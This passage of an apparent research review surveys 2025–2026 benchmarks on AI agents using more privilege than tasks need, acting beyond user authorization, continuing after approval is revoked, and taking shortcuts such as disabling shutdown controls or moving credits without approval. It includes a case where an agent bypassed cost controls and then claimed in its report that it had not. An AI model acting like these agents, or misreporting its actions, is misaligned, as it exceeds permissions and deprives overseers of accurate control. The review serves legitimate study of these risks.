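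The clearest evidence about failures comes from a replication by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, which reran all 544 tasks on eight models. It also tested three small ones among them on a version in which every tool worked on the first try. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of tasks and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With failures, their over-privilege rates were 56.6% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such jump, but after an error it often called tools that didn't exist.

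Before anything goes wrong, models mostly avoid high-privilege tools. The eight models in the replication started with one in 0.2% to 12.9% of tasks, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random among the six tools. This is hard to reconcile with a general attraction to power, though the standard tools may simply look like the more usual way to do the job.

Yang and colleagues think that repeated failures make a model less certain that low-privilege tools can do the job, and one of their transcripts fits this. A user asks Qwen3-4B to correct an article's publication time, and the ordinary publishing tool returns a maintenance notice with a time to retry. The model then writes in its reasoning that an administrator's override can change any field without going through the editorial workflow, and concludes, "That might be the way to go." The reasoning mentions only the correction,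 and the transcript contains no sign of interest in administrator rights for later use, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts.

The set-up also makes switching tools fairly reasonable. The default instructions allow the model to try other tools when one fails, and using a powerful tool carries no penalty. An engineer who cared only about finishing might do the same after two errors in a row. The coding agent with twenty minutes of write access is in a similar position when a deployment tool times out at minute fifteen and a root shell is available. Infrastructure tasks, the closest match to its work, had some of the highest rates in the benchmark, at 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

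### Lasting changes where temporary ones would do

ToolPrivBench sorts its tasks into five categories by what makes the powerful tools excessive. One category, "Temporal Persistence", has a name that sounds close to keeping access. Three of the eleven models had their worst results in that category: GPT-5.2 (16.5%), Claude 4.6 Sonnet (6.6%) and MiniMax-M2.7. Six of the other eight did worst on tools that use administrator rights or skip safety checks.

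The appendix defines the category as making permanent or long-lasting changes when temporary or reversible ones are enough. An example would be permanently opening a network port that the user needs for only an hour. The change lasts, though the agent's permission may end as usual. The definition overlaps with hoarding only when the lasting change itself grants access, such as a permanent role in place of a temporary one. Even then, the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would later use that access.

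The figures for the two models also rest on few cases. The category has 91 tasks, so 16.5% is 15 tasks and 6.6% is 6. GPT-5.2 chose administrator-level tools in 20 of the 139 tasks that tested for them, or 14.4%, which is close to 16.5%. Still, the result suggests that models that otherwise limit their use of privilege do less to limit how long their changes last. That would matter for a lease, because revoking access doesn't undo those changes.

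### Instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use the fewest permissions it can, avoid elevated ones unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. Yang and colleagues found that such an instruction helped, but less after several calls had failed. In the replication by Parkinson and colleagues, the same instruction cut the over-privilege rate from 56.6% to 29.8% for Qwen3-8B, from 18.6% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-v3.2, and from 5.7% to 1.5% for GPT-5.2.

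General safety training helped much less. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, Ministral-8B's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.9% to 6.7%. However, Ministral's over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful ones does not teach it to handle these differently.

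Training models specifically to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice and then used reinforcement learning. A run earned 1 point for finishing with standard tools only, 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying all three standard ones, and −1 for using a powerful tool sooner. Qwen3-8B's over-privilege rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B's rate ended at 18.9% for the version that writes out its reasoning before acting and 39.7% for the other version. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed.

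Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, went further with a model of similar size. On types of task absent from its training, the model finished safely in all 1,020 runs, compared with 689 for the untrained model given the same least-privilege instruction. They trained three copies and reported this result for the most stable one. That copy scored 97.6% on a routine test, while the other two scored about 86%, so a developer who trained only one copy should probably expect a less than perfect result. Still, training seems able to remove most of the over-privilege in these experiments, at least where the test tasks resemble the training ones.

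### Delayed escalation

A model may also choose a powerful tool because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a short note to each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. A model could ignore the note without penalty. They compared five conditions: no help, the least-privilege instruction, the notes, both together, and a control in which the notes listed each tool's response time instead. The whole study, with some smaller variations, included 27,456 runs.

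The privilege notes lowered the over-privilege rate on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 1.5% and had little room to improve. The largest drop was 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. The response-time notes did not significantly lower the rate on any model and raised it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2, so the effect came from the content of the privilege notes rather than the extra text.

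Much of this improvement comes from how OPUR@5 is defined. The metric stops counting the use of a powerful tool as excessive once the model has tried each standard tool once. But every standard tool in the benchmark works on the second call, so the model could still have succeeded with a less powerful tool. A model can therefore improve its score by trying all three standard tools once, getting three errors, and then using the administrator's override.

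Qwen3.5-397B did this in a task about publishing an article. Without the privilege notes or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With the notes, it tried all three standard tools before switching to the same high-privilege one, and OPUR@5 no longer counts that switch. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

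The results for this model across all 544 tasks show how far the measures come apart.

| Help given to Qwen3.5-397B | Over-privilege rate (OPUR@5) | Used any high-privilege tool | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the main measure, but the share of tasks the model finished without a high-privilege tool rose by less than three percentage points. On DeepSeek-v3.2, the notes lowered the over-privilege rate, but the use of high-privilege tools at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Adding the instruction made a real difference, and the 51.1% in the last row is the best result for any model that often used high-privilege tools to begin with.

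This changes how the original rankings look. Kimi K2.5 had an over-privilege rate of 18.0% in the replication, which seems moderate, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks. Qwen3-8B with both kinds of help had a rate of 16.2%, lower than the 27.0% that Yang and colleagues achieved by training it, but it used a high-privilege tool in 63.4% of tasks. The trained model may also have escalated later in some tasks without this showing in its score.

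Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each standard tool once in most tasks, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately left the high-privilege tools alone. It finished only 19.9% of tasks. Stopping early may annoy users, since one more try would have worked, but it lets a person decide whether to use stronger access.

### When the broader tool is easier

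Convenience, as well as failure, can push models towards more access. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a benchmark on skills, which are written guides that tell an agent how to do one kind of task and what it may do along the way. Ten models had to choose the narrowest sufficient skill for each of 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. In another 1,543 requests, they received a skill and had to choose the tools to carry it out. The broader tools usually needed less input. For example, a narrow tool might require a specific folder, while a broad one would act on everything.

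Models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and on 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. When the broader tool was noticeably more convenient, they failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of the tool choices. The models only had to name their choices, so no tool returned an error. They were not instructed to prefer narrow permissions and saw no labels showing each tool's privilege level.

The skill documents stated what the agent was allowed to do, and Li and colleagues conclude that models treat such limits as advice, but their scoring doesn't quite support this. In the tool test, a selection counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one that the skill permits. Adding an unnecessary read-only search to an email task would fail in the same way as picking a tool that deletes the whole mailbox. The failure rates also include cases where the model chose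 nothing usable, about a third of GPT-5.4's failures. The skill test is easier to interpret because over-privilege there always means choosing a skill with a higher privilege level. Models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of the skill choices when the request made the necessary authority plain, and on 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

A task may not even have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products, had more than one minimal set, meaning a set that could not be reduced further, compared with 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so choosing between them means deciding which risk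 to accept. A benchmark with one correct answer per task could mark a defensible choice as excessive.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

The agent is allowed to use all six tools in ToolPrivBench. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied agents that do things their user never asked for. They collected 44 real cases, such as an agent that replied on a forum through its user's account when the user had only wanted it to read the answers. From these they built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what would complete it, and which actions would exceed it. Those actions are possible in the simulated environment but never needed for the task.

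Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of them, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model and program. The rate was almost the same, at 19.1%, among runs that completed the task. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps without completing the task.

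More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as vague wording or an awkward approved route (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). A security test that used only malicious instructions would miss much of the overstepping.

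Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the program, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task, but they caution that it is an association. Asking may prevent mistakes, or careful models may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, every question came after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. Counting those as runs without a prior question would widen the gap to roughly 5% against 25%. Part of that increase would be automatic, because an agent that oversteps early has had little time to ask.

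The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It always answered, approved what was in scope and refused what wasn't, much like the perfectly rational human in the off-switch game. Even so, agents in only 31.8% of runs consulted the user before finishing.

### What the model doesn't know

Agents sometimes overstep because they have no way of knowing the limit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded the actions of three widely used coding agents on tasks involving software operations and prompt injection. Of their 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. When the researchers reran the tasks with the rules written out, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Stated limits were much less effective in FORTIS, probably because the rules here described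 specific boundaries instead of leaving the model to work out the smallest sufficient set of tools.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can misjudge whether a request is authorized even when given the missing information. It uses 135 pairs of requests that are identical except for one fact about authority, such as whether the user's session permits the action. The model should carry out one request in each pair and refuse the other. When ten models could not see the deciding fact, they carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 5.8%. When they could see the user's permissions and who wrote each document, they handled 49% of pairs correctly.

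Nearly all of that gain came from refusing unauthorised requests. Models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised ones, sometimes because the file seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to share it. A deployed agent that makes this mistake might ask for a new approval when it already has the permission it needs, which would look in a log like an attempt to collect extra access.

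### Why taking access doesn't show a wish to keep it

These experiments show that language models often use more access than a task needs, particularly when a tool has just failed, when the broader tool is easier to use, or when nobody has stated the limits. A model trying to finish its task would behave this way in each case. The experiments give models almost no chance to show an interest in access beyond the task, so they don't rule one out.

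In ToolPrivBench, the high-privilege tools are available throughout. The model cannot lose, renew or return them, and there is no later task for which they would be useful. By the earlier calculation, keeping them would be worth nothing, so an agent that cared about future access would choose the same tools as one that didn't. AuthorizationBench comes slightly closer to testing whether agents try to keep access, because some of its tasks contain an old instruction that no longer applies. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate rate for those tasks, and following an outdated instruction may only be inattention. Experiments that withdraw an approval partway through a task test this better.

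A good score on these benchmarks is also weak evidence of how an agent would handle a lease. The coding agent could repair the production service with the narrowest token available, pass every test described here, and then keep renewing that token for hours after the repair. Another agent might take the administrator's override after one error but give it up as soon as the build passed.

The habits these experiments found could still lead to prolonged access. If failed calls lead a model to use stronger tools, an expired token might lead it to seek a longer lease, since expiry also appears as a failed call. To test this, researchers would have to let access expire and give the model some control over its duration, which none of these benchmarks does.

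## Experiments on withdrawing approval during a task

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, showed agents a valid approval, withdrew it while they were working, and recorded whether they went ahead. This is the most direct test so far of what agents do when permission ends partway through a task. In the experiments on excessive access, every permission stayed in force until the run ended.

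### Eighteen tasks that change midway

Each of the 18 tasks in the main study ends with a lasting change to a test service. The agent reads the service's current state, prepares the change and then writes it to the service. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, permits the change only while the approval and the conditions it depends on still hold.

After the agent's first preparation or write returns, the service's owner changes something. Each task has two versions with different changes, making 36 runs per model in each condition. In 22 of the 36, the owner withdraws the approval or cancels the line of work it belonged to. In the other 14, one of the approval's conditions no longer holds, for example because the record the approval referred to has moved to a new version.

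Depending on which of the three conditions it is in, the agent gets no signal, a short factual notice with the result of its preparation, or a status tool it can call at any time. The service applies whatever the agent sends. A separate program then labels each change as authorised or unauthorised, using only the owners' records. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised change.

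| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

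Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API blocked many of its runs under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

The experiment's design explains much of the high number of unauthorised completions in runs without a signal. No tool in that condition could reveal the 22 withdrawals and cancellations, so even a careful agent that finished one of those tasks acted without authority. Those tasks account for 17 of GPT's 25 unauthorised completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30.

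An agent could have found the other 14 changes by reading the record again before writing. GPT still went ahead in 8 of these cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. These cases are better evidence of inattention, because the agents had the rule and could have followed it.

### What a notice changes

In runs with a notice that approval had been withdrawn, GPT, Sonnet and Fable together made one unauthorised completion in 95 runs. Gemma's unauthorised completions fell from 34 to 10. Qwen made 15, but this count overstates its defiance, because in 12 of them it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

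To check that the notice caused the drop, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs, one with the notice and one without. Both runs in a pair had the same task, the same change and identical behaviour up to that point, and the notice arrived before any write. With the notice, unauthorised completions fell from 17 to none in GPT's 20 pairs, from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34, from 15 to none in Fable's 19, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32, and from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22.

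Besides making agents give up, the notice led them to complete more tasks with proper authority. GPT's count rose from 3 with no signal to 11 after a notice, and Sonnet's rose from 2 to 8. At most 14 of the 36 changes left a permitted way to finish, for instance by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again, so GPT found most of the permitted routes. It stopped in nearly all the other runs.

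A status tool helped mainly the model that used it consistently. GPT checked in 34 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs and improved much less. Checking also didn't always prevent unauthorised changes. Fable checked in 13 of its 27 answered runs and made an unauthorised change in 17, so at least three runs contained both, although the check may have come after the change.

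### Full marks for unauthorised changes

Santos-Grueiro also adapted three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The agent had to change an address, process a return or cancel an order. The tasks kept their original tools and scorer, but the agent needed a revocable grant on the customer's account.

In one condition, the grant ended just before the agent's first change to the shop's database. GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made the change in all three runs, and Qwen made it in one. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit because it only compares the database with the expected result. These agents had no chance to notice the revocation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they regard permissions.

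In another condition, agents learned of the revocation from a status query. All four models that made the query withheld the change, and the scorer gave them no successes. A developer who used this scorer as a training reward would therefore reward agents for using revoked access and penalise them for respecting the revocation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Authorization Closure Graph* that a correct final state doesn't show that each step towards it was authorised.

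### Publishing code after approval ends

The study closest to this report's running example of a coding agent used OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested and published the fix. The release instructions included a status command. If the agent lost approval for production, its instructions were to publish to staging, which had its own approval.

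GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice in every condition, for 12 runs per condition. When approval ended silently and the release service didn't check the grant, the agents published to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests every time, so an ordinary review of the result would have found nothing wrong. When the service checked the grant, it rejected every production write attempted after approval was revoked and accepted all 12 writes in the runs where approval still stood.

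After those refusals, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had used the status command before its first attempt to publish. When they got a visible notice instead, they published to staging in all 12 runs. The agents were following the release instructions, but a log of these runs would show a refused write to one system followed by a successful write to another, which looks like an agent searching for a way around a block.

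Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs. They usually failed before reaching that stage, even when approval was not withdrawn, so their results provide almost no evidence about revocation.

### After a refusal

An agent's response to a refused write may reveal more than its first attempt, because the agent can learn from the refusal that something has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, by changing tickets or approvals just before a write. In all 20 refused runs with GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma, the agent read the current state before trying again. These agents then made a total of 19 authorised writes. The system blocked unauthorised writes, so their absence isn't evidence that the agents behaved well, but nothing forced the agents to read the state before retrying. Qwen tended to repeat the same write.

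In one case, an approver authorised two edits to version 7 of a ticket, and all five models sent both edits in a single message. The first edit created version 8, which the approval did not cover, so the second was refused. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket and made the edit under a new approval, Fable sent the edit again and got a new approval, and Sonnet stopped after reading the ticket. An agent can therefore try to use a lapsed permission simply because it batched its work.

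The wording of a refusal can also mislead an agent. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) describes error messages that report that a policy denied a call and then suggest another way to proceed. That suggestion is appropriate for a technical fault, but after a policy denial it leads the agent around the policy.

The tests of PORTICO, the monitor that ends a coding agent's access when a subtask closes, roughly compare behaviour with and without revocation. Santos-Grueiro counted 67 blocked proposals in 20 runs where access ended and 60 in 20 runs where it didn't. Most of these proposals must therefore have been for actions the agents were never allowed to take, rather than for reusing access they had lost. The runs covered only four tasks, so they could easily have missed a small effect of revocation.

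Losing access can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In 42 further runs on real code, agents finished 31 with revocation and all 42 without it. Some rules revoked access too early or left no way to restore it, and sometimes the model did not ask for access again.

### Noticing and carrying on

Other experiments show that telling an agent to stop doesn't always make it stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to run a read-only health check on a server and, after one or two commands, ordered them to halt. When the order appeared in the output of a command, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, never mentioned it or stopped in 20 runs. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but still didn't stop in any of them. They finished the check and then reported that someone had asked them to halt.

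Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even when the order to stop appeared in the command output. In a simpler simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The other five models included Claude Sonnet 5, so the models' age alone doesn't explain the failures to stop.

Attachment to the server access doesn't explain these results well either. When a banner prohibited automated access before work began, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 runs. An agent that valued the access for its own sake should have gone in anyway. It seems more likely that GPT-4o-mini prioritized finishing the check once it had started, although the banner was also easier to see than a line in command output. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, withdrawing in 11 of 20 runs when the prohibition appeared at the start.

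These agents also had weaker reasons to obey than those in the service study. Their task was only to check the server, and they had no advance rule about stopping. A stop command in tool output also resembles a prompt injection, which developers train models to ignore. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests a related situation, in which a user adds to, revises or retracts a request during a long web task, but the agent's permissions stay the same.

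Some models fail to apply a revocation even when they have the information they need. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) gives a model a list of planned actions, the permissions and evidence each one depends on, and then an event such as a revoked grant or an order to stop. The model should suspend the affected actions and continue the rest. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters suspended at most 6% of the newly blocked actions, and Llama-3.1-8B suspended none of 754.

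That score is a little harsh, because only the answer "withdraw" counts. Qwen2.5-7B often answered "verify" or "decline", and it proposed a forbidden action in 31% to 50% of scenarios, compared with 78% to 95% for the other two models. After Abouzahra trained Qwen2.5-3B on worked examples, the model suspended 63% to 86% of the blocked actions. The training taught it how to apply the rules without changing what it could gain from access, which suggests that its earlier failures came from a lack of skill. Training on an earlier set of examples had made it overreact and suspend 26 of 34 actions that still had valid support.

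Santos-Grueiro removed nearly all of this complexity in a further test. The model saw a flag marking an approval as no longer valid and had only to commit the change or abort it. Qwen2.5-7B committed 207 of 215 flagged changes, while Gemma and Sonnet committed none. GPT committed 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid changes, so it was not really distinguishing valid approvals from invalid ones. Gemma aborted more than half of the valid changes. Although Gemma never ignored the flag in this simple test, it made unauthorised completions in 10 of 36 runs with a notice in the longer service tasks. This is consistent with it losing track of the notice while working.

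### Losing track of who has permission

An agent may also have seen a revocation but no longer have the details it needs to tell whether it lost access. Suppose a company gives a manager permission to export data, and the manager passes it on to an agent. If the company later revokes the manager's permission, the agent loses its permission too, unless the company had also given it permission directly. The agent can export data before the revocation in either case, so a record of its permissions at that point doesn't show whether it can still export data afterward.

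*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of such histories that require opposite answers. GPT-5.6 answered both correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, and in none when it had a summary of at most 256 tokens. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so it could not have done better. Long-running agents often condense their own history to save space. If the coding agent did so at minute 15 and left out the lease's end time, it could write at minute 26 without knowing that the lease had ended.

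Models that kept their own notes did better than that, but much worse than when they had an exact record of grants. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes and 94 from the exact record, while Gemma 4 answered 61 and 88. Of the 32 pairs involving expired permissions, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks in 30, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

Separate memory software can cause the same error. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems for agents. None enforced the revocation by default. They could return the old policy ahead of the new one, and agents then acted on it.

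### Separating inattention from attachment

In the service study, GPT, Sonnet and Fable almost always complied when a notice told them their approval had been withdrawn, even though the service would still have accepted their write. This fits inattention much better than an attempt to keep their access, because the notice should have made less difference to models that were trying to keep it. Complying also meant giving up the chance to finish the task, which counts against the idea that these models will always put completion ahead of permission.

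The agents had little reason to want more than that, though. Each approval covered one change and no later work needed it, so the agents gained nothing by keeping access. The prompt stated the rule, and the OpenHands instructions offered a permitted alternative. The agents also couldn't renew an approval, ask for a longer one or create a second credential. The experiments therefore test only whether an agent uses a lapsed permission.

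Sonnet may not have thought to check the approval's status in the 24 runs where it failed to do so. But an agent that gains from an old approval could also do better by not finding out that the approval has ended. If that explains the failure to check, Sonnet should check less often when the work is worth more.

The most useful change would be to keep the notice the same and vary how much the agent still needs access. At minute twenty, the coding agent would get a clear message that its write access has ended and the option to request a renewal. In half the runs, it would still have a second repair to make in production. In the other half, it would have an equally long job that needs no production access, so that both groups have the same amount to keep track of. The experimenter would also vary whether a new approval takes a second or an hour.

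An inattentive agent should misuse the old token about equally often in all four groups, and more often if the experimenter removes the message. By the earlier calculation, an agent that responds to the value of access should renew, or try the old token, most often when a second repair is waiting and approval is slow. Renewing to do the second repair may be entirely proper, so the most informative comparison is between slow and fast approval for the same repair. Leaving the rule out of the prompt in some runs would show how much of the good behaviour depends on it.

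Such an experiment would need far more runs than these studies had. Sonnet had no unauthorised completions in 36 runs with a notice, but its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. An experimenter would need roughly 600 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misuse from 2% to 5%.

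## Experiments on holding on to accounts, resources and running time

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 give an agent more influence over its access and running time. Researchers leave an account with more permissions within reach, put a shutdown timer where the agent can edit it, or ask the agent to stop mid-task. Agents mostly behave well in these tests. When they don't, they usually seem to be trying to finish their task.

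### Seven jobs, each with a shortcut

The jobs closest to a lease come from *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had ten models do seven kinds of office and server work from a command line. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent can scale services down and request a budget extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The shortcut isn't in the prompt, so the agent has to find it in the policy files, logs and tools. Afterwards, a program checks the machine to see whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut.

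Each model ran eight versions of every job three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of those 86 (66.3%). The other eight models took it in 29 of their 1,344 runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did.

Four of the jobs bear on temporary access. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give their separate counts in an online explainer.

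| Job | Shortcut | Cases in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an elevated account that nobody assigned to the agent | 4 (1.7%) |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable or change the shutdown controls | 6 (2.5%) |
| Finish an analysis before the machine's end date | Subvert the shutdown or forge the submission | 17 (7.1%) |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | 2 (0.8%) |

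The figure for the expiring machine overstates how often models tried to keep the machine. The researchers audited all 86 cases with the help of other models and found three probable scoring errors, all in this job. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to tamper with the shutdown, and these were the only cases counted against that model. Without the errors, 14 cases remain (5.8%), and some of those were more about finishing the task than keeping the machine. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the official submission tool blocked and sent its analysis directly to the service behind the tool.

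The clearest case of an agent prolonging its time comes from the training job. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw that a full backup would take longer than the time left, so it stopped the cost-control program and deleted its schedule. It then concluded that it had misread the rules, restored the schedule and exported the model in the approved way. In its final report, it claimed that it had avoided bypassing the controls. A reviewer who checked only that report and the restored schedule would have missed the episode. But the agent restored the schedule before it had finished, and an agent that valued the extra time for its own sake would have had little reason to do that.

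### Shortcuts that are allowed but useless

The eight versions of each job differ in whether the shortcut is allowed, whether it helps, and how much is at stake. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Version | Shortcut | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forbidden | 4 |
| Agent under observation | Forbidden | 6 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Success is critical and nothing carries over afterwards | Forbidden | 3 |
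| Vague policy | Unclear | 14 |
| Permission given | Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Permission given, no benefit | Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Official route blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% therefore combines very different cases. In 18 of the 86, the policy allowed what the agent did. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

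Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was allowed and useful, 4 times when it was useful but not allowed, and once when it was allowed but useless. Both usefulness and permission therefore affected how often they took it. The version in which the shortcut is allowed but useless is a control for misread rules and habits from training.

This control also comes close to testing whether agents collect access for its own sake. Agents could have taken spare accounts or running time for later without breaking a rule, and this happened once in 210 runs. However, each run ended when the job did, so the agents had no later work to save anything for.

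### Blocked routes

Blocking the official route had the largest effect by far, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Agents could then finish the job only by taking the shortcut, and most left it unfinished. In the credits job, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1 had the same shortfall, but it took the credits from another team and wrote that Finance would sort it out later.

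In 74 of the 83 cases that remained after the audit, the agent had tried the official route before taking a shortcut. In 78 of the 83, the agent linked the shortcut to the job in its own text. Models in ToolPrivBench also moved to stronger tools after ordinary ones failed.

A small follow-up tested simple remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs with the most cases. Without the remedies, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt and an accepted way to report being stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. With the accepted way to report, 14 of the 18 runs ended in such a report. In some of the remaining cases, Gemini 3 Flash switched on a maintenance override it wasn't allowed to use, completed the last two stages of a deployment and then switched the override off.

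### Deadlines, threats and other pressure

Calling the job critical made no difference in *Instrumental Choices*, but pressure had a large effect in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave twelve models a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model could finish only by breaking the rule. The tasks covered computer security, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and acquiring resources. All the dangerous tools were simulated.

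On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks without pressure and in 46.9% with it. The pressure consisted of up to twelve messages, each more urgent than the last and often from someone more senior. Depending on the run, the messages concerned deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more authority, or weakening oversight. Models used the forbidden tool more often under each of these six kinds of pressure.

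| Model | No pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

Some of this increase may come from the extra time. A model gets at most 12 turns in a run without pressure, while the pressure messages can add as many as 144 more, and a single use of the forbidden tool counts. A model that gives up on the task also gets another message urging it to continue. A fairer comparison would send the same number of neutral messages. But models that gave in did so on average at the second or third message, so the extra time probably isn't the main cause.

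The results of *PropensityBench* and *Instrumental Choices* may conflict less than they appear to. The version of *Instrumental Choices* that described success as critical left the official route open, so an agent under pressure could still do the task properly, which was not possible in *PropensityBench*. Pressure may matter mainly when an agent has no permitted way to finish, but neither study tested that combination directly.

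Tool names also made a large difference. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. For example, they renamed a tool that forced higher privileges to read logs so that it appeared to enable "direct log access". The functions and warnings stayed the same, but o4-mini's rate of using forbidden tools under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. When asked, models nearly always answered that they were not allowed to use these tools. A company that relies on an agent to recognise elevated access should therefore probably give its tools plain names.

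### Ten tasks in one session

In *Instrumental Choices*, each job starts with a new machine and an empty conversation. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) instead gave a model ten Linux administration tasks in a row, on one machine and in one conversation. The model could see the names of the tasks still to come, so it had some reason to keep useful tools or access for later. Seven models each did the ten-task sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

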